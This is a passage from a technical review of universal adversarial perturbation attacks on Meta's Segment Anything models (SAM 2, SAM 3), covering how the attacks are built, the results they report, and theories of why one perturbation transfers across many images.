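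At 10/255, this attack lowered the mask overlap of SAM2.1-T on DAVIS from 85.4 to 17.2 per cent, whereas UAP-SAM2 left the same model with 52.08 or 48.47 per cent. The frames and prompts differ, but the newer attack's task was harder in one respect because users marked the object with a complete mask instead of a click. Much of the overlap that remains under UAP-SAM2 is therefore due to the limitations of that attack.

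### Memory, encoder or training data

SAM 2 seems to resist DarkSAM better than SAM does, and Zhou and colleagues mention its memory, its architecture and its more diverse training data as possible reasons. They do not vary these separately, but their still-image results suggest that memory is not the main reason. DarkSAM patterns recomputed on SAM2-T with clicks left scores of 64.38 per cent on stills from YouTube-VOS, 52.99 on DAVIS and 64.38 on MOSE. SAM 2's memory is empty when it segments a single image, so it can't have protected these masks.

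The architecture is a plausible reason. SAM's decoder receives one grid of features, while SAM 2's also receives finer features from the early stages of Hiera, which an attack may disturb less. Encoder size is an unlikely explanation, since SAM2-T has the smallest of the four encoders. The pretraining method is also unlikely, because SAM's and SAM 2's encoders both began as masked autoencoders, as *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model* (2024) notes.

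Ravi and colleagues also changed the training data, adding 50,900 videos of their own and a further internal collection to SA-1B. They randomly altered the colour and geometry of the training videos, whereas SAM was trained without augmentation. These changes don't train the model to resist optimised noise, although they might make its features somewhat more stable.

Testing DarkSAM on a version of SAM 2 trained only on SA-1B could help show whether the architecture or the training data causes the attack to fail on SAM 2. Ravi and colleagues trained such a version, and its one-click mIoU on SAM's 23 test datasets was 58.9 per cent, compared with 58.1 for SAM and 61.9 for SAM 2 with the full data. If DarkSAM, recomputed with the same settings, also failed on the SA-1B version, the architecture or training procedure would be the likelier cause, whereas success would point to the additional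 data. The released SAM 2 was trained on the full mixture, so an outside team would probably have to train the SA-1B version again.

Whatever the cause, it offers little protection against an attack on the memory. On DAVIS, the memory-based attack reduced the J&F scores of XMem and Cutie, two video models older than SAM 2 and its dataset, to 24.0 and 18.3. It reduced the score of SAM2.1-T to 17.8 and that of the larger SAM2.1-B+ to 12.1. All four models had clean scores between 86 and 89.

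## Attacking SAM 3's decision that a concept is present

When a user clicks on an object, SAM and SAM 2 only have to segment it. When the prompt is a phrase such as "striped cat", SAM 3 also has to decide whether the image contains any matching objects. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (August 2026) and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026) present universal attacks on this decision. The second paper is from the group behind DarkSAM and UAP-SAM2.

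### From a phrase to a set of masks

SAM 3 has one encoder for the image and another for the phrase. Carion and colleagues first trained the two together on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, so that an image and a matching description have similar features. The image encoder does not receive the phrase, so its features are the same for every prompt, as in SAM. A fusion encoder then combines the image features with the phrase.

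The next stage, the detector's decoder, uses 200 learned vectors called object queries. Each query proposes one candidate with a box, a mask and a score $\ell_i$ for how well it matches the phrase. Most candidates are useless for any given phrase, so the model needs a rule for discarding them.

Carion and colleagues found it hard for a query to both recognise and locate an object, because recognition depends on the whole scene while location is a local matter. They therefore added a presence token, an extra vector that proposes no object and only estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. All candidates share its output, $p$. The final score of a candidate is

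$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns each number into a probability. Carion and colleagues count only candidates that score above 0.5, and the SAM 3 examples in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the guide to a widely used software library, set the same threshold.

Suppose SAM 3 outlines a cat correctly, with a query probability of 0.9 and a presence probability of 0.9. The score is their product, 0.81, and the model keeps the mask. If a perturbation lowers the presence probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the score falls to 0.45 and the model discards the mask, even though the outline is still correct. The model also discards the masks for every other cat in the picture, because their scores are multiplied by the same presence probability and cannot rise above 0.5.

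An attacker can also lower both factors. Reducing each from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a score of 0.49, which is again too low. Removing this cat through presence alone requires shifting the presence value before $\sigma$ by about 2.0, while a combined attack requires shifting both values before $\sigma$ by about 1.3 each.

When a user marks a single object with clicks or a box on a single frame, Carion and colleagues set the presence probability to 1, since the user has already shown that the target is there. They also trained the presence token only on concept prompts.

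### Four losses and a hundred images

Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) computes one perturbation that should make SAM 3 lose whatever concept the user names. It combines four losses. The first moves the image encoder's features $\phi$ away from their clean values:

$$D_{\text{feat}}=\frac{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2^2}.$$

This is the distance that Croce and Hein maximised on SAM, divided by the size of the clean features. The second loss, $L_{\text{score}}$, takes the ten candidates with the highest final scores and penalises any score above a set margin.

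The other two losses deal with candidates that survive the threshold anyway. $L_{\text{area}}$ shrinks the masks of the three highest-scoring candidates. $L_{\text{dice}}$ reduces their overlap with the masks SAM 3 produced for the clean image. It measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The attack minimises

$$0.5\,L_{\text{score}}+0.15\,L_{\text{area}}+0.5\,L_{\text{dice}}-D_{\text{feat}}.$$

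The UCD team used 50 images from LVIS and 50 from SA-Co, with up to four phrases per image, each naming something in the image. They made two updates per image, only 200 in total, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

They did not try the reverse attack, in which SAM 3 would mark things that are not there. Such an attack could well succeed, because the query scores receive no correction during training when the concept is absent, which leaves the presence score as the model's main protection against false detections.

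To test the perturbation, the team drew 100 images from each of five datasets, repeated the draw three times and averaged the results. Their main measure is mask average precision (mask AP), which compares the masks SAM 3 keeps with the datasets' annotations. The evaluator ranks the predicted masks for a category by score. A mask is correct if its IoU with an annotated object that hasn't already been matched reaches a set threshold. At each point in the list, precision is the share of masks so far that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects found. AP averages precision over all levels of recall, then over ten IoU thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent, and finally over categories.

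| Dataset | Clean mask AP | Mask AP under UCD |
|---|---|---|
| SA-Co Gold | 65.68 | 18.69 |
| LVIS | 64.00 | 30.51 |
| RefCOCO | 57.30 | 13.77 |
| PhraseCut | 34.34 | 9.44 |
| OpenImages | 75.85 | 21.23 |
| Average | 59.43 | 18.73 |

SAM 3 keeps almost half of its AP on LVIS but 24 to 28 per cent on the other datasets, even though half of the surrogate images came from LVIS. The perturbation is therefore not simply fitted to the dataset that supplied those images.

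The absolute values depend heavily on the small samples. Carion and colleagues measured an AP below 50 on LVIS, compared with 64.00 here. They also warn that AP becomes noisy with large vocabularies, because most phrases then occur only once in the test set. Many phrases must also occur only once in a sample of 100 images. This noise is too small to explain a fall of 40 points, but differences of one or two points between attacks mean little.

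The team also report cgF1, a measure introduced by Carion and colleagues. It multiplies a score for the masks of concepts that are present by the correlation between the model's yes-or-no decisions about presence and the truth. It therefore also covers phrases that name something absent. Averaged over SA-Co Gold and LVIS, cgF1 fell from 50.32 to 20.49.

Average AP fell from 56.73 at a budget of 4/255 to 18.73 at 8/255 and 5.81 at 16/255. The threshold probably contributes to the steep fall between the first two, since an object whose score drops from 0.81 to 0.55 is still detected, while a slightly larger drop removes it. But the optimisation may also have weakened the attack at 4/255. The team used the optimiser Adam, whose first step moves each value by about the learning rate, here 0.03. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is nearly the whole budget of 8/255 and almost twice the budget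 of 4/255. If the team kept this rate for the smaller budget, the search was very coarse.

### SAM 3.1 and clean video frames

The same perturbation, not recomputed, lowered the average AP of SAM 3.1, a later release, from 45.75 to 13.66. SAM 3.1 kept 30 per cent of its clean AP and SAM 3 kept 32, so the update made the model no more robust to this attack, as far as these results show. SAM 3.1's clean AP in this test was surprisingly low, almost 14 points below SAM 3's.

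In a further test, the team used 50 videos of 15 frames each, with 200 phrases in total. They added the perturbation to the first frames of each video and scored only the remaining, clean frames.

| Attacked frames | Clean frames scored | Mask AP without attack | Mask AP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 |

Some damage carries over, but most of the AP remains even after 14 attacked frames. Gebremedhin and colleagues did far more harm to SAM 2 by attacking only the first frame, partly because they computed a separate perturbation for each video. SAM 3 also has a detector, which SAM 2 lacks, that searches every frame anew for the phrase, so it can still find an object missed at the start once the frames are clean.

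The UCD team attribute the carried-over damage to SAM 3's video memory, which works much like SAM 2's. A filter that hides a tracked object once the detector has missed it on more frames than it has matched it may also contribute. An object that the detector found once and then missed on a dozen attacked frames could therefore stay hidden on the next clean frame. Telling how much each contributes would require scoring the memory and the filter separately.

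### Searching for the hardest prompt

UCD is computed and tested only with phrase prompts. The September attack, AdvPCS, is designed to work against phrase, click and box prompts with a single perturbation, which is computed using the prompts on which it is least effective.

For each training frame, the attack compares several candidates of each prompt type:

- A large language model rewrites the phrase in several ways with similar meaning.
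- Three clicks lie towards the left, the centre and the right of the object.
- One box fits the object, and others around the same centre are 15 and 30 per cent larger.

The attack keeps the candidate of each type for which SAM 3's detector is most confident that the target is present. In effect, it solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{j}\;\max_{P\in C_j(x)}\;c(x+\delta,P),$$

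where $j$ runs over the three prompt types, $C_j(x)$ contains the candidates of type $j$, and $c$ is the detector's confidence. A perturbation that defeats the most resistant candidate should also defeat the easier ones. With three clicks and a few boxes to choose from, though, this is a modest search, and a user may well find a harder prompt.

The losses then push both the presence value $p$ and the query values $\ell_i$ towards −4.6, a probability of 1 per cent. If both reach that target, a candidate scores 0.0001. The query loss has five times as much weight for boxes as for the other prompts, because boxes proved the hardest to attack. A further term penalises differences between the three prompt types, so that the perturbation doesn't work on phrases but fail on boxes.

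AdvPCS applies its squared error to the values before $\sigma$, whereas UCD penalises the probabilities after it. The slope of $\sigma$ is only 0.0099 at a presence probability of 0.99, compared with 0.25 at 0.5, so UCD's score loss has a weak gradient for the concepts that SAM 3 recognises most confidently. AdvPCS's gradient is twice as large for a concept at 0.99 as for one at 0.5, because the first concept's value before $\sigma$ is twice as far from the target.

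For video, AdvPCS adds a loss on how the memory changes from frame to frame. Let $m_i$ be the memory features stored for frame $i$, and $o_i$ the object pointer, a vector that summarises the tracked object. Write $\Delta m_i=m_i-m_{i-1}$ and $\Delta o_i=o_i-o_{i-1}$ for the changes since the previous frame. The attack minimises

$$\cos\big(\Delta o_i^{\text{adv}},\,\Delta o_i^{\text{clean}}\big)+\cos\big(\Delta m_i^{\text{adv}},\,\Delta m_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

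If the object moves to the right in the clean video and the memory changes to match, the attacked memory should change in a different direction, ideally the opposite one. Unlike UAP-SAM2's memory term, this loss doesn't require consecutive attacked frames to look different. The cosine ignores the size of a change, so the encoder can represent the frames almost identically as long as the small remaining differences point in a different direction from those in the clean video.

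### Phrases, clicks and boxes

The AdvPCS team computed every perturbation on SA-Co, with a budget of 10/255. They used 100 videos of 15 frames for the video attack and 1,500 single frames for the image attack, and went through the data 15 times. The table gives SAM 3's mIoU against the datasets' annotations, first on clean inputs and then on attacked ones.

| Prompt | Dataset | Images | Videos |
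|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | SA-Co | 87.54 → 0.07 | 68.48 → 0.00 |
| Click | YouTube-VOS | 74.17 → 0.09 | 85.29 → 6.29 |
| Click | MOSE | 78.90 → 0.84 | 69.12 → 8.17 |
| Click | DAVIS | 68.21 → 0.32 | 69.73 → 7.89 |
| Box | YouTube-VOS | 88.19 → 4.18 | 88.28 → 39.62 |
| Box | MOSE | 86.54 → 7.95 | 75.15 → 25.20 |
| Box | DAVIS | 87.98 → 3.95 | 88.14 → 41.13 |

The attack reduced the score for phrases to almost nothing. It also reduced the video score for phrases from 68.73 to 1.32 per cent on SAM 3.1, and from 73.52 to 12.50 per cent on EfficientSAM3, a smaller model distilled from the series.

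The score rule offers a simple explanation for why SAM 3 fails completely when prompted with phrases. A phrase contains no location, so the detector must find the object, and if every candidate scores below the threshold, the output is empty. A click supplies a location, and a box also supplies an approximate outline. Under Carion and colleagues' rule for single frames, these prompts also bypass the presence score, so the attack has to corrupt the features SAM 3 uses to draw the mask. It evidently does, which is unsurprising because the presence score, the queries and the click-based masks all depend on the same image encoder.

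Extra clicks help a little. On video, the average mIoU under attack rose from 7.45 per cent with one click to 20.58 with four, then fell to 19.71 with five. The average without the attack also rose, from 74.71 to 83.35, so SAM 3 still lost about three quarters of its score with five clicks.

The table reports results for phrases only on SA-Co, and for clicks and boxes only on the other three datasets. The attack's greater effect on phrases could therefore come partly from SA-Co being the dataset used to compute the perturbation. The gap between clicks and boxes is more reliable, because both were tested on the same datasets. The paper's text presents 17.48 and 25.90 per cent as phrase results on YouTube-VOS and DAVIS, but its table lists them as averages for clicks over three models.

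That gap is much wider on video than on images. With boxes, an average of 35 per cent remains on video and 5 per cent on images, possibly because SAM 3 can process a box in two ways. The detector can treat it as an example of a concept, or the tracker can treat it as the outline of one object to follow. AdvPCS's main losses act on the detector, so boxes would hold up better on video if the video tests relied mostly on the tracker and the image tests on the detector. The paper doesn't describe the process in enough detail to tell whether they did.

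### Older objectives on the new model

Both teams also recomputed older attacks on SAM 3. Both comparisons include S-RA, a region-level attack on SAM. UCD's also includes CPA, the cross-prompt attack by Long and colleagues, and GRAT, an encoder-based attack designed to transfer to models adapted from SAM. The AP column averages the five image datasets, and the mIoU column averages the seven video tests in the previous table.

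| Objective | Mask AP, UCD's comparison | Video mIoU, AdvPCS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 59.43 | 77.74 |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 73.67 |
| S-RA | 58.46 | 40.02 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 29.83 |
| CPA | 47.54 | not tested |
| GRAT | 21.76 | not tested |
| UCD | 18.73 | not tested |
| AdvPCS | not tested | 18.33 |

The two studies agree about DarkSAM but disagree about S-RA and UAP-SAM2, which are nearly harmless in one and strong in the other. The studies use different measures and different prompts, with only phrases in UCD's tests and clicks or boxes in six of the seven AdvPCS tests. But the most likely cause of the disagreement is how long each team optimised the attacks. The UCD team gave every older attack the same 200 updates as their own. The AdvPCS schedule for images comes to 22,500 updates if each uses one frame, and the budget is a quarter larger. UCD's comparison therefore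 mainly shows which objectives work quickly, and gives little evidence of how much damage the slower ones could do with more updates. Neither team tested the other's attack, so their results don't establish which is stronger.

DarkSAM's failure must come from the newer networks or from how its objective is optimised on them, not from the presence score. Zhou and colleagues designed that objective for clicks and boxes, so it should still succeed with those prompts if the presence score were what protected SAM 3. Yet it lowered the average by only four points in tests that mostly used them, and it had already done poorly on SAM 2's still images.

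In the table, GRAT achieves 93 per cent of UCD's reduction in AP even though it uses neither the phrase nor the presence score. This suggests that SAM 3's main weakness is still in the image encoder's features, as it was in SAM. UCD's experiments mostly support this. Removing the feature loss weakened the attack more than removing any other loss. AP still fell to 26.42 when the perturbation was trained with a grid of clicks instead of phrases, and to 27.71 when the phrases were assigned to the wrong images. Both versions kept about four fifths of the full effect without a correct phrase.

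The result for training with one phrase per image instead of four fits less well. The attack left 46.00 AP, although the feature loss doesn't depend on phrases. So either the losses on the output matter too, or results vary a good deal between runs of only 200 updates.

The UCD paper describes the presence decision as a new attack surface and cites an ablation as support. Attacking presence alone left an AP of 57.34, attacking the query scores alone left 37.45, and attacking their product left 18.73. The first result is little evidence that presence is a weak spot. However, AP may understate the effect somewhat, because it depends on how the masks are ranked. A lower presence score shrinks all the scores for a phrase in an image by the same factor, which keeps their order the same and does not lower AP until the scores fall below the threshold.

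The jump to 18.73 is hard to interpret because the full attack used all four losses, and the paper doesn't specify which losses the other two versions kept. If they kept the feature loss, it is strange that the presence version did almost no damage. If they dropped it, the jump includes the feature loss's contribution and can't be attributed solely to combining the two scores.

The AdvPCS team give a different reason for attacking the detector. Under three older attacks, SAM 3's mIoU and the detector's confidence fell together. The lower confidence could have caused the failures, but distorted features could also have caused both declines. Carion and colleagues' design allows a more direct test. When a concept is known to be in the image, as in many counting tasks, one can set the presence probability to 1 and use only the query scores. Running SAM 3 this way on attacked images would measure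 how much of the loss passes through the presence score. Neither study reports this test.

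## Why one perturbation works on many images

The attacks on SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3 optimise different losses, but each computes a pattern on a limited set of images that also damages the masks of images outside that set. The networks must therefore respond to small changes in similar ways across images. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proposed four explanations for this similarity, all based on experiments with image classifiers.

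### Three images with two pixel values each

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the attacker wants to raise some quantity, such as the error of the mask. A small change $\delta=(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ raises it by

$$g\cdot\delta=g_1\delta_1+g_2\delta_2,$$

where $g$ is the image's sensitivity, the gradient of the error with respect to the pixel values. In a real network $g$ varies from image to image, and the attacker has to find one $\delta$ that suits all the different $g$.

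If three images have sensitivities (3, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0.5), the pattern $\delta=\varepsilon(1,1)$ raises their errors by $4\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and $2.5\varepsilon$, for a total of $8.5\varepsilon$. The pattern $\varepsilon(1,-1)$ would raise the second image's error by $4\varepsilon$ instead, but even using the best pattern for each image would increase the total to only $10.5\varepsilon$.

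Three other images might have sensitivities (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2). These vectors are about as long as the previous three, so each image is about as easy to attack on its own. But the vectors sum to zero, so for any $\delta$ the three changes in error also sum to zero, and a pattern that harms one image must help another. Whether a universal perturbation exists therefore depends on how well the sensitivities align as well as on how large they are.

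The sensitivities only need to line up weakly. Suppose each image's gradient is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part that is ten times as long as $c$ and unrelated across images. Any two of these gradients look almost unrelated. But when the attacker adds up the gradients of $n$ images, the shared part grows in proportion to $n$, while the sum of the individual parts grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The two are equally long after 100 images. This may be why attackers need so few images.

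An attacker can also succeed with the sensitivities that sum to zero in two situations. In the first, the attacker only needs to change the output, in any direction. The pattern $\varepsilon(1,1)$ shifts the three images by $4\varepsilon$, $-2\varepsilon$ and $-2\varepsilon$, which are all nonzero. In the second, the response is curved. If $\delta=(0,t)$ and the error of every image contains an additional term $t^2$, the errors change by $t+t^2$, $t+t^2$ and $-2t+t^2$. These changes are 12, 12 and 3 at $t=3$, and 6, 6 and 15 at $t=-3$, so the pattern harms all three images whether the attacker adds or subtracts it.

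### Boundaries that curve the same way

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) explains these perturbations by the curvature of a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two classes have equal scores. A perturbation changes an image's label when it carries the image across this boundary.

Suppose first that the boundary is flat near each image, so the shortest path from the image to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. If these perpendiculars lie close to an $m$-dimensional subspace for nearly all images, then a vector with length of order $\sqrt m$ times an image's distance from the boundary is enough to move most images across it. Random noise would need a length of order $\sqrt d$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and is usually far larger than $m$.

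This result has two weaknesses. First, it guarantees only that either adding or subtracting the vector changes each image's label, and which one works may differ between images. The sensitivities that sum to zero have the same problem. Second, the perpendiculars of a deep network spread over many more dimensions than the network has classes, so the guarantee holds only for vectors too long to explain why faint patterns work. The same team's earlier study, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a random vector from the 100 leading dimensions of the perpendiculars. It fooled the network on nearly 38 per cent of images, far fewer than the patterns computed by the study's algorithm.

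Curvature can remove both weaknesses. Suppose the boundary is a circle with a radius of 10, and an image lies inside it, 1 unit from the edge. If the image moves parallel to the nearest part of the edge, in either direction, it leaves the circle after $\sqrt{10^2-9^2}\approx4.4$ units. It would never cross a flat boundary this way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary that bends around the image positively curved. If many images have positively curved boundaries along the same directions, one vector can move all of them across.

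Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that there is an $m$-dimensional subspace in which, for nearly every image and direction, the boundary lies inside a circle of radius $1/\kappa$. Then some perturbation in that subspace changes the label of at least a share $1-\eta$ of the images, and its length is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\eta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

again in units of the image's distance from the boundary. For a radius of 10, a subspace of 100 dimensions and 90 per cent of images, the limit is 5.6. So a universal perturbation would need to be at most 5.6 times as long as the shortest image-specific one. The proof also shows that the attacker needs no optimisation within the subspace, because random vectors from it should work.

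The team tested that prediction on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They measured the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images, averaged it, and kept the directions where the average was most positive. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85 per cent of unseen images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars, which ignores curvature, did worse.

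Universal perturbations from the 2016 algorithm also pointed along directions in which the boundary was strongly curved, though the algorithm does not explicitly use curvature. Such directions are rare, and the boundary was nearly flat along random ones. Because a subspace contains many different vectors, the explanation also accounts for why many different universal perturbations fool a single network and why retraining the network on a handful of them works poorly.

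The success of the random vectors is good evidence in the case of LeNet. For networks trained on ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show example cross-sections of the boundary but do not report a comparable test with random vectors. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so networks that do not satisfy it could still have universal perturbations for other reasons.

### Directions that stretch the features of many images

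Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, leave the boundary aside and look for the small change that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers. Let $f(x)$ be the output of that layer. For a small $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which one feature changes with one pixel value. To find a universal perturbation, they add up the disturbance over $n$ images:

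$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty=\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q.$$

The expression $\|\cdot\|_q^q$ sums the $q$-th powers of the absolute changes in the features. With $q=2$ and a limit on the length of $\delta$ instead of its largest value, the solution is the leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another, which is the input direction that the stacked matrix stretches most. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead limit the change to each pixel value and mostly use $q=10$, which emphasises the features that change most.

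The stacked matrix for 64 images and an early layer of the VGG-19 classifier would take up about 30 terabytes, so the algorithm never builds it in full. It starts from an initial pattern and computes how much each feature would change. It raises these changes to the ninth power and multiplies the result by the transposed Jacobians, which gives one number per pixel value. It then uses the signs of these numbers as the next pattern and repeats, typically for a few dozen rounds. The finished pattern moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget.

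With 64 images and a budget of 10 steps, the best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60 per cent of 50,000 other ImageNet images, VGG-16 on 52 per cent and ResNet-50 on 44 per cent. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56 per cent. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the 2016 algorithm with 128 images, it reached only about 20 per cent, and it needs roughly 3,000 images to reach 60. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later took up the singular-vector method.

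These results show that an input direction that strongly disturbs the features of a few images usually disturbs those of others. Khrulkov and Oseledets computed one singular vector for the whole set and did not compare the vectors of single images, so the results don't show that every image has the same leading singular vector. A larger disturbance within a network also doesn't always fool more images. On VGG-16, targeting the layer whose features were disturbed most gave a fooling rate of 50 per cent, while targeting a layer disturbed less than a fifth as much gave 52 per cent.

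Patterns computed from early layers tended to work best, and many of them look like dense collections of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these patterns disrupt edge detection, which the later layers depend on. If so, the shared directions exist because the early layers process every image in much the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a visual comparison with published pictures of what activates individual neurons.

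### A pattern with features of its own

Both of these explanations treat the perturbation as a disturbance of the image. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue instead that a universal perturbation contains strong features of its own and that the image acts as noise added to them.

Their evidence comes from separately feeding a classifier the image, the perturbation, and the sum of the two. For each input, they record the scores of all 1,000 classes, then calculate how strongly the lists correlate. If the scores for the sum correlate more strongly with those for the perturbation than with those for the image, they conclude that the perturbation dominates.

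They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs added together. In 445 cases VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96 per cent of the time that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. When they added moderate random noise instead of a second photograph, the scores for the noisy and clean images still had a correlation of 0.91.

A universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 classify images as sea lions behaved very differently from noise. The scores for the attacked image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the clean image. Universal perturbations with no target class also dominated the scores, but less clearly. With image-specific perturbations, the scores for the attacked image still resembled those for the clean image rather than those for the perturbation, even though VGG-19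 misclassified the attacked image. An image-specific perturbation evidently works only in combination with the image it was made for.

Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of photographs used to compute a perturbation made little difference, as expected if images act as noise to it. They computed targeted perturbations from four datasets and added them to ImageNet photographs. With perturbations computed from ImageNet itself, GoogLeNet assigned 59.9 per cent of the photographs to the target class, averaged over eight target classes. The figure was 59.8 per cent with COCO, 58.9 with Pascal VOC and 60.0 with Places365, a collection of scenes. Perturbations computed from blank white images or random noise worked less well. The perturbation therefore has to withstand the structure of real photographs in particular, so "noise" describes them only loosely.

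*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* supports the idea in other ways. The researchers cut targeted patterns into patches and tested each patch alone. The most effective patches contained something a person could recognise from the target class, such as part of a bird. Universal patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the effect of image-specific patterns fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. These results would be expected if universal patterns carry recognisable features and image-specific patterns depend on matching the details of a particular image.

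The correlations describe the result of a successful attack, but they don't explain why such a faint pattern can produce such strong features. This could happen because the network's decision boundaries are curved, or because the network strongly amplifies changes in certain input directions.

### Weakness along the directions that carry accuracy

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the sensitive directions exist because the network needs them to tell classes apart.

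They repeated the curvature measurements of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues separately for each class. Moving almost any image along a direction with strong positive curvature raised the score of the associated class. For example, a deer was classified as a frog whether the team added faint diamond-shaped stripes to the image or subtracted them. The curve of the class score along such a direction had nearly the same shape for most images. Other parts of the image only moved the whole curve up or down, so a single pattern could work on most images.

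Jetley and colleagues next tested whether classifiers need these directions. They projected each image onto a small number of directions, discarding everything else, and measured the classifier's accuracy. A relatively small number of the most strongly curved directions often recovered most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. They then measured how much of several kinds of adversarial perturbation, including universal ones, lay within the subspaces these directions span. The more useful a subspace was for classification, the larger the share of the perturbation it contained.

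They also ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, within one subspace at a time. It succeeded with small perturbations in the subspaces that supported accurate classification and needed much larger ones in the others.

If a network's accuracy and vulnerability depend on the same directions, removing some of those directions should reduce both. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, by shrinking 2,000 test images and enlarging them again, which discards fine detail. They did the same to images attacked with perturbations that DeepFool had computed for the unmodified network, and then made the perturbations stronger.

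| Width after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Fooled at original strength (%) | Fooled at 5 times the strength (%) | Fooled at 10 times the strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 32.75 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 35.55 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 41.65 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

Shrinking protects well against perturbations at their original strength and reduces accuracy only slightly. But most of the protection disappears when the perturbations are ten times as strong, even though their length at a width of 100 pixels is still only about 1.5 per cent of the image's. These perturbations were made for the network without shrinking, so an attacker who took the shrinking into account could make more effective ones.

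Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing these directions to gain robustness must also lower accuracy. This holds for the networks they tested, but a network can also learn to use its input differently. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* reports a ten-class ResNet-18 classifier that was right on 95.7 per cent of clean images and less than 1 per cent of attacked ones. Another ResNet-18, trained on perturbed images with a budget of 8/255, was right on somewhat fewer clean images (87.6 per cent) but far more attacked ones (59.2 per cent).

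Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made a related argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature non-robust if it helps to predict the right class but a small perturbation can reverse its meaning. A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to avoid such features. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* describes their main experiment, which goes as follows:

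1. Choose a wrong class at random for each training image.
2. Add an image-specific perturbation that makes an existing network report that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the wrong class, and train a new network on the mislabelled collection.
4. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Nearly every training label looks wrong to a person, and only the perturbation consistently links an image to its label. Yet the new network classifies ordinary images far better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the perturbations contain real information about the classes.

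*Distinctive Properties* repeated the experiment with ten classes, so chance accuracy was 10 per cent. Image-specific perturbations gave an accuracy of 74.5 per cent on ordinary images, and universal ones gave 23.2 per cent. When each perturbation was computed for a group of images, accuracy generally declined as the group grew, to 57.4 per cent with 8 images, 34.3 with 16 and 21.8 with 32. Universal perturbations therefore seem to use some features that help with classification, but only a small part of those that image-specific perturbations use.

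In a published reply, Gabriel Goh (2019) questions what the new network learns from. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, such as a clearly visible shape, but it can strengthen one slightly. Across a whole training set, this slight link to the label might be enough to learn from. Goh calls this robust feature leakage. *Distinctive Properties* acknowledges the possibility and includes analyses intended to limit how much of its result leakage could explain. If leakage is large, the 23.2 per cent overstates how much universal perturbations depend on non-robust features.

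The argument from useful directions is weaker for universal perturbations than for image-specific ones. It explains well why accurate classifiers have sensitive directions, but less well why many images share some of these directions, because the perturbations that work on many images contain the least information about the classes.

### How far the explanations fit SAM

All these experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and output class scores. SAM's encoder is a vision transformer, and SAM outputs masks without class labels, so the results may not hold for it.

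The singular-vector explanation is the easiest to translate because it concerns features and not labels. Croce and Hein's attack on SAM maximises the sum of the squared distances $\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi(x_i)\|_2^2$. For a small $\delta$ this is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|J(x_i)\,\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $J$ is now the Jacobian of SAM's image encoder. It is Khrulkov and Oseledets' objective with $q=2$, applied to the encoder's final output instead of an early layer. The success of the attack on unseen photographs suggests that SAM's encoder also has input directions that stretch the features of many images.

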